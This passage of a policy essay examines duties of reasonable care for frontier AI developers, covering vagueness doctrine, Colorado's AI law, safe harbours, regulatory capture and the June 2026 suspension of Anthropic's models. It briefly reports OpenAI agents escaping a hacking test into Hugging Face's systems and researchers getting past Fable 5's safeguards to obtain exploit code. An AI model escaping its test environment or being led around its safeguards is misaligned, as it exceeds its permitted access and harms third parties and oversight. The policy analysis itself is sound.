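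A legislature could write a probability into the law, such as one in 1,000 a year. This would settle the disagreement between the two officials, but somebody would still have to estimate the probability for each model. For biological weapons, even a randomised trial couldn't determine whether chatbots helped novices at all.

### How an uncertain duty changes behaviour

Developers who don't know how much care a court will demand may take either too much or too little, according to *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission. Craswell and Calfee published an article on the same problem the next year, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

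In a simplified version of their model, a developer chooses the level of care with the lowest total cost to itself:

cost of care + (chance of being held liable × expected harm)

Suppose a developer has three options. Taking no extra care costs nothing and leaves expected harm of $100 million, for example a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster. Moderate care costs $40 million and cuts expected harm to $40 million. Maximum care costs $65 million and cuts it to $30 million. Moderate care is best for society because care and expected harm together total $80 million, compared with $100 million for no extra care and $95 million for maximum care. The table shows what the developer expects to pay under different legal conditions, in millions of dollars.

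| | No extra care | Moderate care | Maximum care | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost to society | 100 | 80 | 95 | |
| The law clearly requires moderate care | 100 | 40 | 65 | Moderate |
| Chances of liability are 1, 0.8 and 0.1 | 100 | 72 | 68 | Maximum |
| Chances of liability are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 | 50 | 56 | 74 | None |
| The developer always pays for the harm | 100 | 80 | 95 | Moderate |

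In the third row, the developer takes too much care. Moving from moderate to maximum care costs another $25 million and prevents only $10 million of harm. But it also cuts the chance of liability from 80 percent to 10 percent, so expected damages fall by $29 million, from $32 million to $3 million. The developer is paying mostly to reduce its chance of being found liable. A jury affected by hindsight might produce odds like these if it blamed almost every developer whose model had caused a disaster and excused only the most cautious.

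In the fourth row, the developer takes too little care. Moderate care would prevent $60 million of harm for $40 million, but it would save the developer only $34 million in expected damages, because the developer has a good chance of escaping liability however much care it takes. This could happen if victims often couldn't prove which company's model an attacker had used. A clause in SB 1047 addressed that problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions, and the harm they caused, back to the model.

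Calfee and Craswell show that developers can take too much care even if courts are right on average and equally likely to err in either direction. Developers' incentives also depend on how much they would pay for narrowly failing the test. Negligent defendants sometimes have to pay for all the harm that follows, including harm that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented, so narrowly failing is very expensive. If they paid only for the extra harm their carelessness caused, narrowly failing would cost little, and developers would have no reason to be too careful. Some would still take too little care, because they might not be held liable.

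Lawmakers can correct either error by changing the damages, if they know which one they face. With the odds in the third row, cutting damages by a quarter changes the developer's costs to $75 million, $64 million and about $67 million, so it chooses moderate care. With the odds in the fourth row, doubling damages changes the costs to $100 million, $72 million and $83 million, with the same result. Raising penalties to make up for offenders who escape, which is the usual advice, would make the over-careful developer's problem worse. Nobody has figures like these for AI companies, so a legislature would be guessing whether to raise or lower damages.

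For the largest disasters, developers seem more likely to take too little care than too much. A $10 billion disaster might bankrupt a developer after it had paid $2.5 billion. With the odds in the third row, its expected costs would then be $25 million, $48 million and about $66 million, so it would take no extra precautions. Making developers pay for all harm regardless of care, as in the last row, would also fail, because the developer still couldn't pay the full amount. A duty enforced only through damages is weakest against the catastrophes that these bills are about. SB 1047 and the Senate draft both included audits and the power to stop a release, which don't depend on whether a company can pay afterwards.

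### The case for and against the duty

The requirements of a duty of reasonable care can change without an amendment. Before July 2026, a developer testing its agents' hacking skills might have argued that an escape into other companies' systems was hard to foresee. No leading developer could argue that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The standard of care for such tests became stricter within days, while SB 53's definition of a safety incident stayed the same. Changing a compute threshold or a list of required safeguards would have taken a new law or regulation.

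A duty of reasonable care also covers risks that lawmakers didn't list. SB 1047 named harms from weapons, cyberattacks and models acting with little human supervision, and added other grave harms "of comparable severity". A company couldn't defend itself by saying that its framework didn't mention a danger.

But that reach has limits, as the Hugging Face attack shows. SB 1047's duty concerned only the risk of critical harm, and hacking one company wouldn't normally cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage. California would have had to argue that the attack revealed a risk of something much worse. The ban on unreasonable risk also exempted models used only for training or reasonable evaluation, which is when the escape happened. The bill's duty to report incidents within 72 hours would have been more useful, because it covered models that acted without a user's request if doing so demonstrably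 raised the risk of critical harm.

The duty's supporters also argued that it would place little burden on careful companies. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If those claims are true, the duty mainly burdens any companies that don't live up to them, and it gives the state a way to identify them.

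The strongest objection is that courts would have few chances to explain what the duty means. Judges gradually clarified what makes an apartment "habitable" because tenants sued often. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and the relevant disasters are rare or have never happened, so a developer might wait many years for a useful decision and rely on its lawyers in the meantime. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article that models how companies respond to the odds that their legal position is correct, finds that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time and that clearer law tends to produce more compliant positions. A regulator can slow this decline by clarifying the law or by reminding companies that it is still ambiguous.

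Judges are also poorly placed to decide how much testing a new kind of model needs, and a ruling after a disaster comes too late for the victims. These objections are strongest against a duty that only courts enforce. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of each developer's compliance, under rules written by a state agency, so developers would have had some guidance before any court ruled. Whether the duty is too vague to be constitutional is a separate question.

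## Are such duties too vague to enforce?

Companies may argue that a duty such as reasonable care is so unclear that enforcing it would violate the US Constitution, or they may accept that it is lawful but say it is too uncertain to plan around. American courts rarely accept the constitutional argument against business regulation. The planning argument is stronger, and lawmakers can do more to address it.

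### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, US courts refuse to enforce a law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Diver links the doctrine to transparency, his term for using words with a settled meaning. A clearly worded law can therefore satisfy the doctrine even if it serves its purpose badly.

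The Supreme Court explained the reasons for the doctrine in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Grayned had joined a protest outside an Illinois high school, and the city prosecuted him under a ban on noise that disturbs a school session. The Court said that vague laws trap innocent people, leave police, judges and juries to make policy case by case, and deter people from lawful speech. But it upheld the ban, because people could judge a noise by whether it disrupted classes at that school at that time.

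Context also gives meaning to a ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as in SB 1047. The bill defined critical harm by its causes and size, and the leading developers already publish assessments of whether their models could help someone build a weapon. Such a ban protects less well against arbitrary enforcement, because it sets no figure for how likely the harm must be.

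In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected a shop's vagueness challenge to a village law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court said the vagueness test is looser for business regulation because companies can study a law before they act and ask officials what it means. It also tolerates more vagueness when penalties are civil, and when a law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. SB 1047 had civil penalties and covered a few rich companies, which helps it under this test, but its ban on release didn't depend on what the developer knew. The test is stricter for laws that restrict speech, and people disagree about whether a model's output is its developer's speech.

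### Unreasonable prices and unreasonable risks

In *Nash v. United States* (1913), officers of a company that sold turpentine and rosin argued that antitrust law, which the Supreme Court had recently limited to "unreasonable" restraints of trade, was too vague for a criminal case. Justice Holmes rejected the argument, writing that a person's fate often depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree. A killing, for example, may be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on how dangerous the act was by common experience. The Court reversed the convictions for other reasons.

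Eight years later, in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Court struck down a ban on charging an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. The government had prosecuted a St. Louis grocer over the price of sugar. The ban specified no cost, profit margin or market price as a baseline, so he couldn't know what a jury would compare his price with.

A duty to avoid unreasonable risk from AI falls between these cases. Learned Hand's test supplies a method, and SB 1047 would have required courts to consider what comparable developers do. But there is no common experience of AI catastrophes, so officials could disagree about how likely a disaster must be before a risk is unreasonable, much as two juries might disagree about a fair price for sugar. A duty to take reasonable care is safer from a vagueness challenge than a ban on release, because a court can at least compare a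 developer's precautions with those of others.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that part of a federal sentencing law was too vague. The law lengthened sentences for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which it defined to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to ignore what the defendant had actually done, imagine an ordinary version of the crime, estimate how risky it was and decide whether that was risky enough. However, the Court said it didn't doubt that laws applying a test like "substantial risk" to real-world conduct are constitutional.

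In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar clause in immigration law. Deportation is a civil matter, but the Court applied its strictest vagueness test because the consequences are so severe. Justice Gorsuch, who cast the deciding vote, argued that many other civil penalties are harsh enough to deserve the same treatment. A company facing an order against its main product would probably cite his argument.

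An official applying an unreasonable-risk test to AI would normally look at a specific model, its test results, its safeguards and who can use it. *Johnson* allows tests that are applied to real-world conduct in this way. The official would come closer to the fault the Court found in *Johnson* by imagining a typical attacker and a typical model instead of using that evidence. Lawmakers can guard against this by requiring officials to base decisions on what was known about the particular model at the time.

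Two data-security cases may be the best guide, because they concern a broad duty and modern computer systems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can sue companies for "unfair" practices under a law that doesn't mention cybersecurity. After hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times, the FTC sued, and Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of the security it needed. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015, because the law requires companies to weigh costs against harm and Wyndham could have read the FTC's security guide and its complaints against other companies.

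The FTC lost in 2018, when another appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical testing company. The order required a "reasonably designed" security programme but didn't tell LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific. So a state could probably sue a frontier developer for taking too little care, but any resulting court order would have to name the required tests or safeguards.

Under these precedents, a civil duty like SB 1047's would probably survive a challenge to its wording as a whole. A developer might still win an individual case if it had no way to foresee what the state would require.

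EU law has a similar principle, called legal certainty, under which rules must be clear enough for people to foresee their effects. The EU's Court of Justice accepts broad wording, even where large competition fines depend on it, if a company could work out its position with good legal advice, which the big AI developers can get.

### What happened to Colorado's duty of care

Colorado passed the broadest state AI law in 2024, and its effective date was later moved to 30 June 2026. The law required developers of AI systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, rather than from catastrophes. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reports that xAI sued on 9 April 2026. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks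 later, but only xAI argued that the law was too vague; the department's own complaint relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

xAI pointed out that the law didn't define "reasonable care" or "reasonably foreseeable". The law also banned discrimination based on "perceived" traits without specifying whose perception counted, and made an exception for efforts to redress "historical discrimination" without specifying how far back the history went. The attorney general would both write the rules and enforce them, and xAI argued that he could use this power against his political opponents. It also asked for the stricter test that applies to speech.

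xAI's complaint about "reasonable care" looks like its weakest argument, since courts have applied that phrase for more than a century and *Nash* allowed a similar test even in a criminal case. The gaps in the definitions are more serious, because a developer could take great care and still not know which outcomes the law required it to prevent.

No court has ruled on these arguments. xAI, the Justice Department and the state jointly asked for a pause because legislators were expected to rewrite the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado granted the request on 27 April in its *Minute Order* (2026). The order bars the attorney general from investigating or taking enforcement action under the law until 14 days after the court rules on a future xAI motion to block it. The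 order also covers any replacement passed in the same session.

The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what legislators dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the annual impact assessments. Companies must now tell people when an automated tool will influence an important decision, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and offer human review if commercially reasonable. Existing discrimination law still applies.

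The governor had wanted changes since he signed the original law, and he published a plan for a narrower one in March, before xAI sued. The lawsuit and the Justice Department's support for it probably added pressure.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supports state AI laws, suggests that the rewrite may have left xAI with little to sue over, though xAI can still try. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (27 November 2026) reports that Colorado had just adopted its final rules, which gave xAI 28 days to ask the court to block the new law. The court's order sets no date for enforcement to begin if xAI never files.

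### The trouble with planning

A developer has to reserve chips, hire testers and choose safeguards months before it releases a model. Under a duty of reasonable care, it learns whether those choices were good enough only when an official or jury reviews them, perhaps after a disaster. With no past rulings to study, it may spend heavily on unnecessary precautions or break the law by accident. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that unclear scope leads to weaker compliance, higher enforcement costs and more lawsuits. Unclear duties should have much the same effects, which hurt the public as well as developers.

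Broad wording is riskiest for small companies, if a law covers them. Colorado's new law has no exemption for small businesses, and Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026) complains that the law's only allowance for size is the phrase "commercially reasonable", which sounds generous "until an Assistant Attorney General decides what it meant". Large banks have compliance departments to deal with such phrases, but small lenders often don't.

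Officials sometimes answer this objection by promising to be lenient. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the new law. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise doesn't bind later decisions and gives no examples of an egregious violation. He asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The rules came out in late November, about six weeks before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crenshaw is right about the promise, especially since Weiser's second term ends in January 2027.

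This objection is strong for a law that covers thousands of ordinary businesses, but weaker for frontier developers, which already claim to judge catastrophic risks before each release and could show an official how they did it. They can plan for a duty to test, keep records and match their competitors' precautions. A ban on unreasonable risk would be much harder to plan for, because it applies however careful they have been.

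Colorado's new law makes uncertainty about its requirements less risky for companies. A company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can penalise it, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). This works for a missing notice, but it would do little good if a developer had published the weights of a dangerous model, because people would have copied them long before the 60 days were up.

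### Safe harbours

Lawmakers can also attach a safe harbour to a broad duty, for companies that want certainty. Such provisions can provide anything from weak evidence of compliance to a complete defence.

| Device | What the company does | What it gains | Can the state still win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signs and follows the Code | It may rely on the Code to show compliance | Yes, if the company breached the AI Act anyway |
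| EU harmonised standard | Follows an official technical standard | A presumption that it meets the duties the standard covers | Yes, by disproving the presumption |
| Colorado 2024, presumption | Meets the law's specific duties and the attorney general's rules | A presumption that it took reasonable care | Yes, with evidence of carelessness |
| Colorado 2024, defence | Follows a recognised framework, and finds and fixes its own violation | A defence against the attorney general | Not if the company proves both |

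The EU Code is less of a safe harbour than people often assume. The AI Act lets providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until official standards exist, but only the standards create a presumption of compliance. No official standard for general-purpose models appears to be in force. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code and may take their commitments into account when it sets fines. So signing mainly changes what officials will examine, and it saves the company from designing and defending its own method.

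Most leading Western developers signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that it can accept a broad duty to reduce risk if someone writes out the steps. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Detailed guidance doesn't reassure a company that thinks the details require more than the law does.

Colorado's 2024 law imposed a broad duty of reasonable care, but presumed that a developer had met it if it completed a list of specific tasks, such as documentation and disclosure. The list addresses much of xAI's complaint that "reasonable care" was undefined, because it gave developers a place to start. However, the attorney general could still try to show that a developer that completed the tasks had been careless.

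An early version of California's bill SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that California enacted SB 813 in 2026. How much certainty a certificate gives developers depends on its effect in court. A developer can rely on a certificate that provides a defence almost as it would on a rule, but one that a jury may weigh with the other evidence works more like expert advice. If the certificate is a defence and the certifier was careless, injured people can't recover damages from a developer that did what the certifier asked.

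### Guidance, standards and court decisions

A regulator can also explain a broad term without promising protection. Colorado's new law applies only if a tool "materially influences" a decision, a phrase open to many readings. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state considered more than 60 comments on its first draft, then added a framework for deciding when a tool does so. It adopted the rules a little over three months after the first draft in August, which is fast compared with waiting for lawsuits to define the term.

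Diver notes that even a phrase like "unreasonable risk" could become as clear as an age limit if everyone it applied to came to understand it the same way. Guidance can produce that shared understanding fairly quickly when the rule covers a handful of developers.

Technical standards clarify these duties less than their detail suggests. Colorado's 2024 defence named the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Both mostly describe how an organisation should find, measure and manage its risks. The NIST framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so a developer could follow it faithfully and still accept a 5 percent chance of disaster. It therefore does not settle which risks are "unreasonable".

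Court decisions can settle such questions one at a time, but judges sometimes turn a sensible decision into a bad rule. In 1927 the Supreme Court heard a case about a truck driver killed by a train at a crossing with a poor view. Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who can't otherwise be sure the track is clear must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.*, Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out may be useless or even dangerous, because a train can arrive while the driver walks back to his seat. The Court limited the earlier decision and left juries to decide whether a driver had been careful enough.

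Courts will issue few judgments about frontier AI, so regulators' complaints and settlements may have to help show companies what such duties require, as the FTC's did in Wyndham's case. If California's suit against OpenAI ends in a settlement that describes how to isolate agents during hacking tests, other developers will have a good idea of what the state expects.

### Does everyone copy the minimum?

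The usual worry about a safe harbour is that companies will do only what it requires. American copyright law provides some evidence. Since 1998, websites have avoided paying damages for their users' copyright infringement if they meet certain conditions, such as promptly removing material after a complaint. Many sites do little more. YouTube went further and built Content ID, which checks uploads against copyright owners' files, but it also faced a billion-dollar lawsuit from the media company Viacom and had business deals with music companies. Companies seem to exceed the minimum when they have another reason to do so.

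The effect of a safe harbour also depends on whether it is absolute or only a presumption. Suppose it requires $40 million of precautions and leaves $40 million of expected harm. A new safeguard then becomes available that costs $10 million and would prevent $25 million of that harm. If the safe harbour is absolute, a developer that cares only about its own costs won't buy the safeguard, because it isn't liable for the harm either way. If the safe harbour is only a presumption, a court might set it aside and hold the developer liable. The developer will buy the safeguard if it puts the chance of that above one in four, because its expected liability without the safeguard would then exceed $10 million.

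Copying can help. Any one developer could cause a disaster, so the danger depends heavily on the least careful of them, and a good minimum raises that company's precautions. Copying does harm when better methods appear and the minimum stays the same, which could happen within months with frontier models.

Courts have long held that a defendant can be negligent even when following common practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugboat owners didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because radios were cheap and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt them.

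Lawmakers can keep some of that pressure by making a safe harbour expire, perhaps after a year for frontier models, and by denying it to a company that knew of a serious danger the safe harbour didn't address. An expiry date reduces certainty only a little, since companies know it in advance. The exception for known dangers reduces it more, because courts would have to decide what a company knew, but a developer that acts on its own test results would be at little risk of losing the safe harbour.

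## Does official discretion lead to inconsistency and capture?

Even if a broad legal test is constitutional, officials may apply it inconsistently, deciding similar cases differently. A regulator may also be captured, meaning it comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Researchers have measured both problems outside AI. In AI law, most of the evidence comes from June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic suspend its two newest models.

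### Asylum judges and bank supervisors

Asylum decisions are useful for studying inconsistency because officials apply a broad legal test thousands of times a year. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag studied several sets of US asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Clerks assign cases largely at random, so judges in the same court should see similar applicants. But in the Miami court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. The two judges can't have been applying the same test, though the study can't show which was right.

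Inconsistency doesn't prove capture. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks and rate them on the same scale. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Where state supervisors were more lenient, more banks failed. The paper found no support for the idea that state officials were going easy on possible future employers. They seemed instead to give more weight to the local economy.

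Lambert (2019) found stronger signs of capture in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, which covers US commercial and savings banks. Regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied. Those banks were also riskier and less profitable, so good behaviour doesn't explain the leniency. Banks choose whether to lobby, though, so Lambert had to rely on statistical corrections instead of random assignment.

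In their edited collection of case studies, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and Moss count regulation as captured only if the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns it away from the public interest. They think people allege capture more often than they prove it, and that capture is often partial.

Regulators of frontier AI will make too few decisions for studies like these. If officials suspend one model a year, nobody will be able to calculate a suspension rate for each official. Outsiders can only compare the reasons officials give in each case, so it matters a great deal whether officials publish them.

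### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

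The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Both are standards that do not specify how capable a model must be or how likely its misuse must be. The letter also covered foreigners from every country, although the regulation concerns only some countries.

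It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Three advisory opinions that the department issued between 2009 and 2014 treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The government could reply that users can distil a model from its answers, as Anthropic itself has warned. But the essay notes that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, a program's machine-readable form, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government's position in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, where he thought answers that help people build cyberweapons might themselves be controlled technology.

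Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department gave the company no specific reasons. Rozenshtein reports a fuller account from David Sacks, who claimed that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic agreed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

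If that is right, the department treated like cases differently, since it did not impose a similar order on the other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives also said the threat was overstated. The government could answer that Fable 5 was different because a small gap in its safeguards might lead to a larger one and expose the abilities of Mythos 5. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials relied on that argument.

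The government also treated OpenAI differently. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. No public evidence settles whether they were. If they were, that would be the opposite of capture, but still an abuse of official discretion.

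### Little review and a conditional ending

Few people could check the decision, because the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications but not "is informed" letters. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order reflected the department's "evaluation of the risks" and declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

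Court review was limited too. The statute in Justia's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets people comment on federal rules and ask courts to overturn arbitrary decisions. In 1991, ACUS, the federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, said a similar exemption in an older export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

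A company can still argue that the department went beyond its statutory powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, did so in a lawsuit on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the order is not neutral. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

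The department partly relaxed the order on 26 June, letting a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the rest on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also wrongly flags ordinary coding requests more often.

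In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of these commitments remain undisclosed and that the letter promises no notice, hearing or appeal before the department acts again. Other developers therefore can't learn from the case what would get their own models suspended.

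The order did have the advantage of speed. The department acted three days after the release, without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. If the danger had been as serious as Sacks claimed, acting that quickly could have prevented great harm.

### Anthropic's proposed suspension power

The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would make a suspension much harder to impose. Even before the June order, the company had wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but afterwards it had another reason to care how the government did so.

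| | June 2026 order | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Technology essential to national security; unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Source of the danger | Not specified | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
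| Other agencies | No formal review | Barred from suspending a model |
| Court review | After the order, on narrow grounds | Before any suspension |

Outside evaluators registered with the department would assess developers periodically and have 72 hours to notify it of any imminent risk. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft to Reuters as a way to "block or deter dangerous deployments". According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A judge who must hear both sides and give reasons would be an improvement on a private letter with a 90-minute deadline.

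The main criticism is that a company wrote the limits on a power that officials could use against it. Hashim argues that the draft puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety.

The draft's harm figures deserve particular suspicion, although they are already in California's SB 53. There they define the disasters that developers must plan for, while in the draft they set the minimum for government intervention. A low figure makes a planning duty more demanding, but a high minimum for intervention protects a company that wants to keep selling. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by early November had caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Because the draft's test concerns future risk, a judge could act before such a disaster, but the Commerce Department would have to convince the judge that one was close.

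The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's own proposals from June. The company then suggested that an agency might seek remedies if an assessment found a "significant risk" of catastrophe, imminent or not, or if a developer hadn't completed the required evaluations. It also suggested temporary measures that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

Writing a draft isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, since Congress hasn't adopted it and companies often know things that lawmakers need to hear. A better question is whether each clause has a good public reason. The June order is a good reason to require a judge's approval, but it is much harder to find one for barring every other agency from acting, whatever it discovers. That bar also may not prevent another order like June's, because the government could argue that an export licence requirement isn't a suspension.

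### Lobbying over numbers

Businesses can still influence a numeric threshold while regulators are setting it. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared more than 30 federal rules with almost 1,700 comments on the proposed versions. Agencies tended to change the final rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in the direction other groups asked for. The study doesn't prove capture, because businesses may have offered better information.

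AI thresholds face the same pressure. California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue figure to answer opponents, and Sacks argued that the low compute threshold in Anthropic's draft would help rich developers. A company can gain from a loose threshold that exempts it or from a strict one that burdens its rivals.

Lobbying over a number is easier to see than lobbying over a decision. The SB 53 figure was in the bill, so journalists could report that it had risen fivefold, and the new figure applied to every developer. The public learned the terms of the June order only because Bloomberg published the letter. But a bad number is harder to correct, because it stays in force until lawmakers change it, while a new official can reverse a bad decision in a day.

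### Which safeguards would help?

Publishing the reasons for decisions would be the least burdensome safeguard. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council lost in court to MetLife largely because the judge could compare its decision with its published guidance. A regulator that suspended one model for an ability other models shared would have to explain publicly why it treated them differently. Officials could withhold technical details that might help attackers until the developer had fixed the flaw.

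Outside panels do little to reduce inconsistency when officials are closely divided. Suppose 10 percent of officials would suspend a certain model. If one official chosen at random decides each case, two identical models get different results 18 percent of the time. If three officials decide by majority vote, the figure falls to about 5 percent. But if 30 percent would suspend the model, a panel only reduces the figure from 42 to 34 percent, and if officials are evenly split, a panel makes no difference. Panels correct for a few eccentric officials, but where expert disagreement is widespread, as it is about many AI risks, they also need a clearer test.

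Review by a judge protects companies best, but waiting for a ruling can allow serious harm. Suppose a dangerous model would do $200 million of harm a day while a court considers the case, and suspending a safe model would cost $20 million a day. Suspending first is then better if the chance that the model is dangerous is more than one in eleven. An order that takes effect immediately but expires after a short period, such as ten days, unless a judge renews it would avoid the delay and still protect companies. Officials should have to give written reasons when they issue the order, so that the judge has something to review.

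Evaluators that developers don't control could give officials and judges better facts. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of auditor independence in an experiment with more than 400 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

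Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That rule wouldn't stop an evaluator from being lenient to win next year's contract. Anthropic's June framework suggested stronger protections, including a common industry fund and random assignment of highly rated evaluators. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for putting both into the bill.
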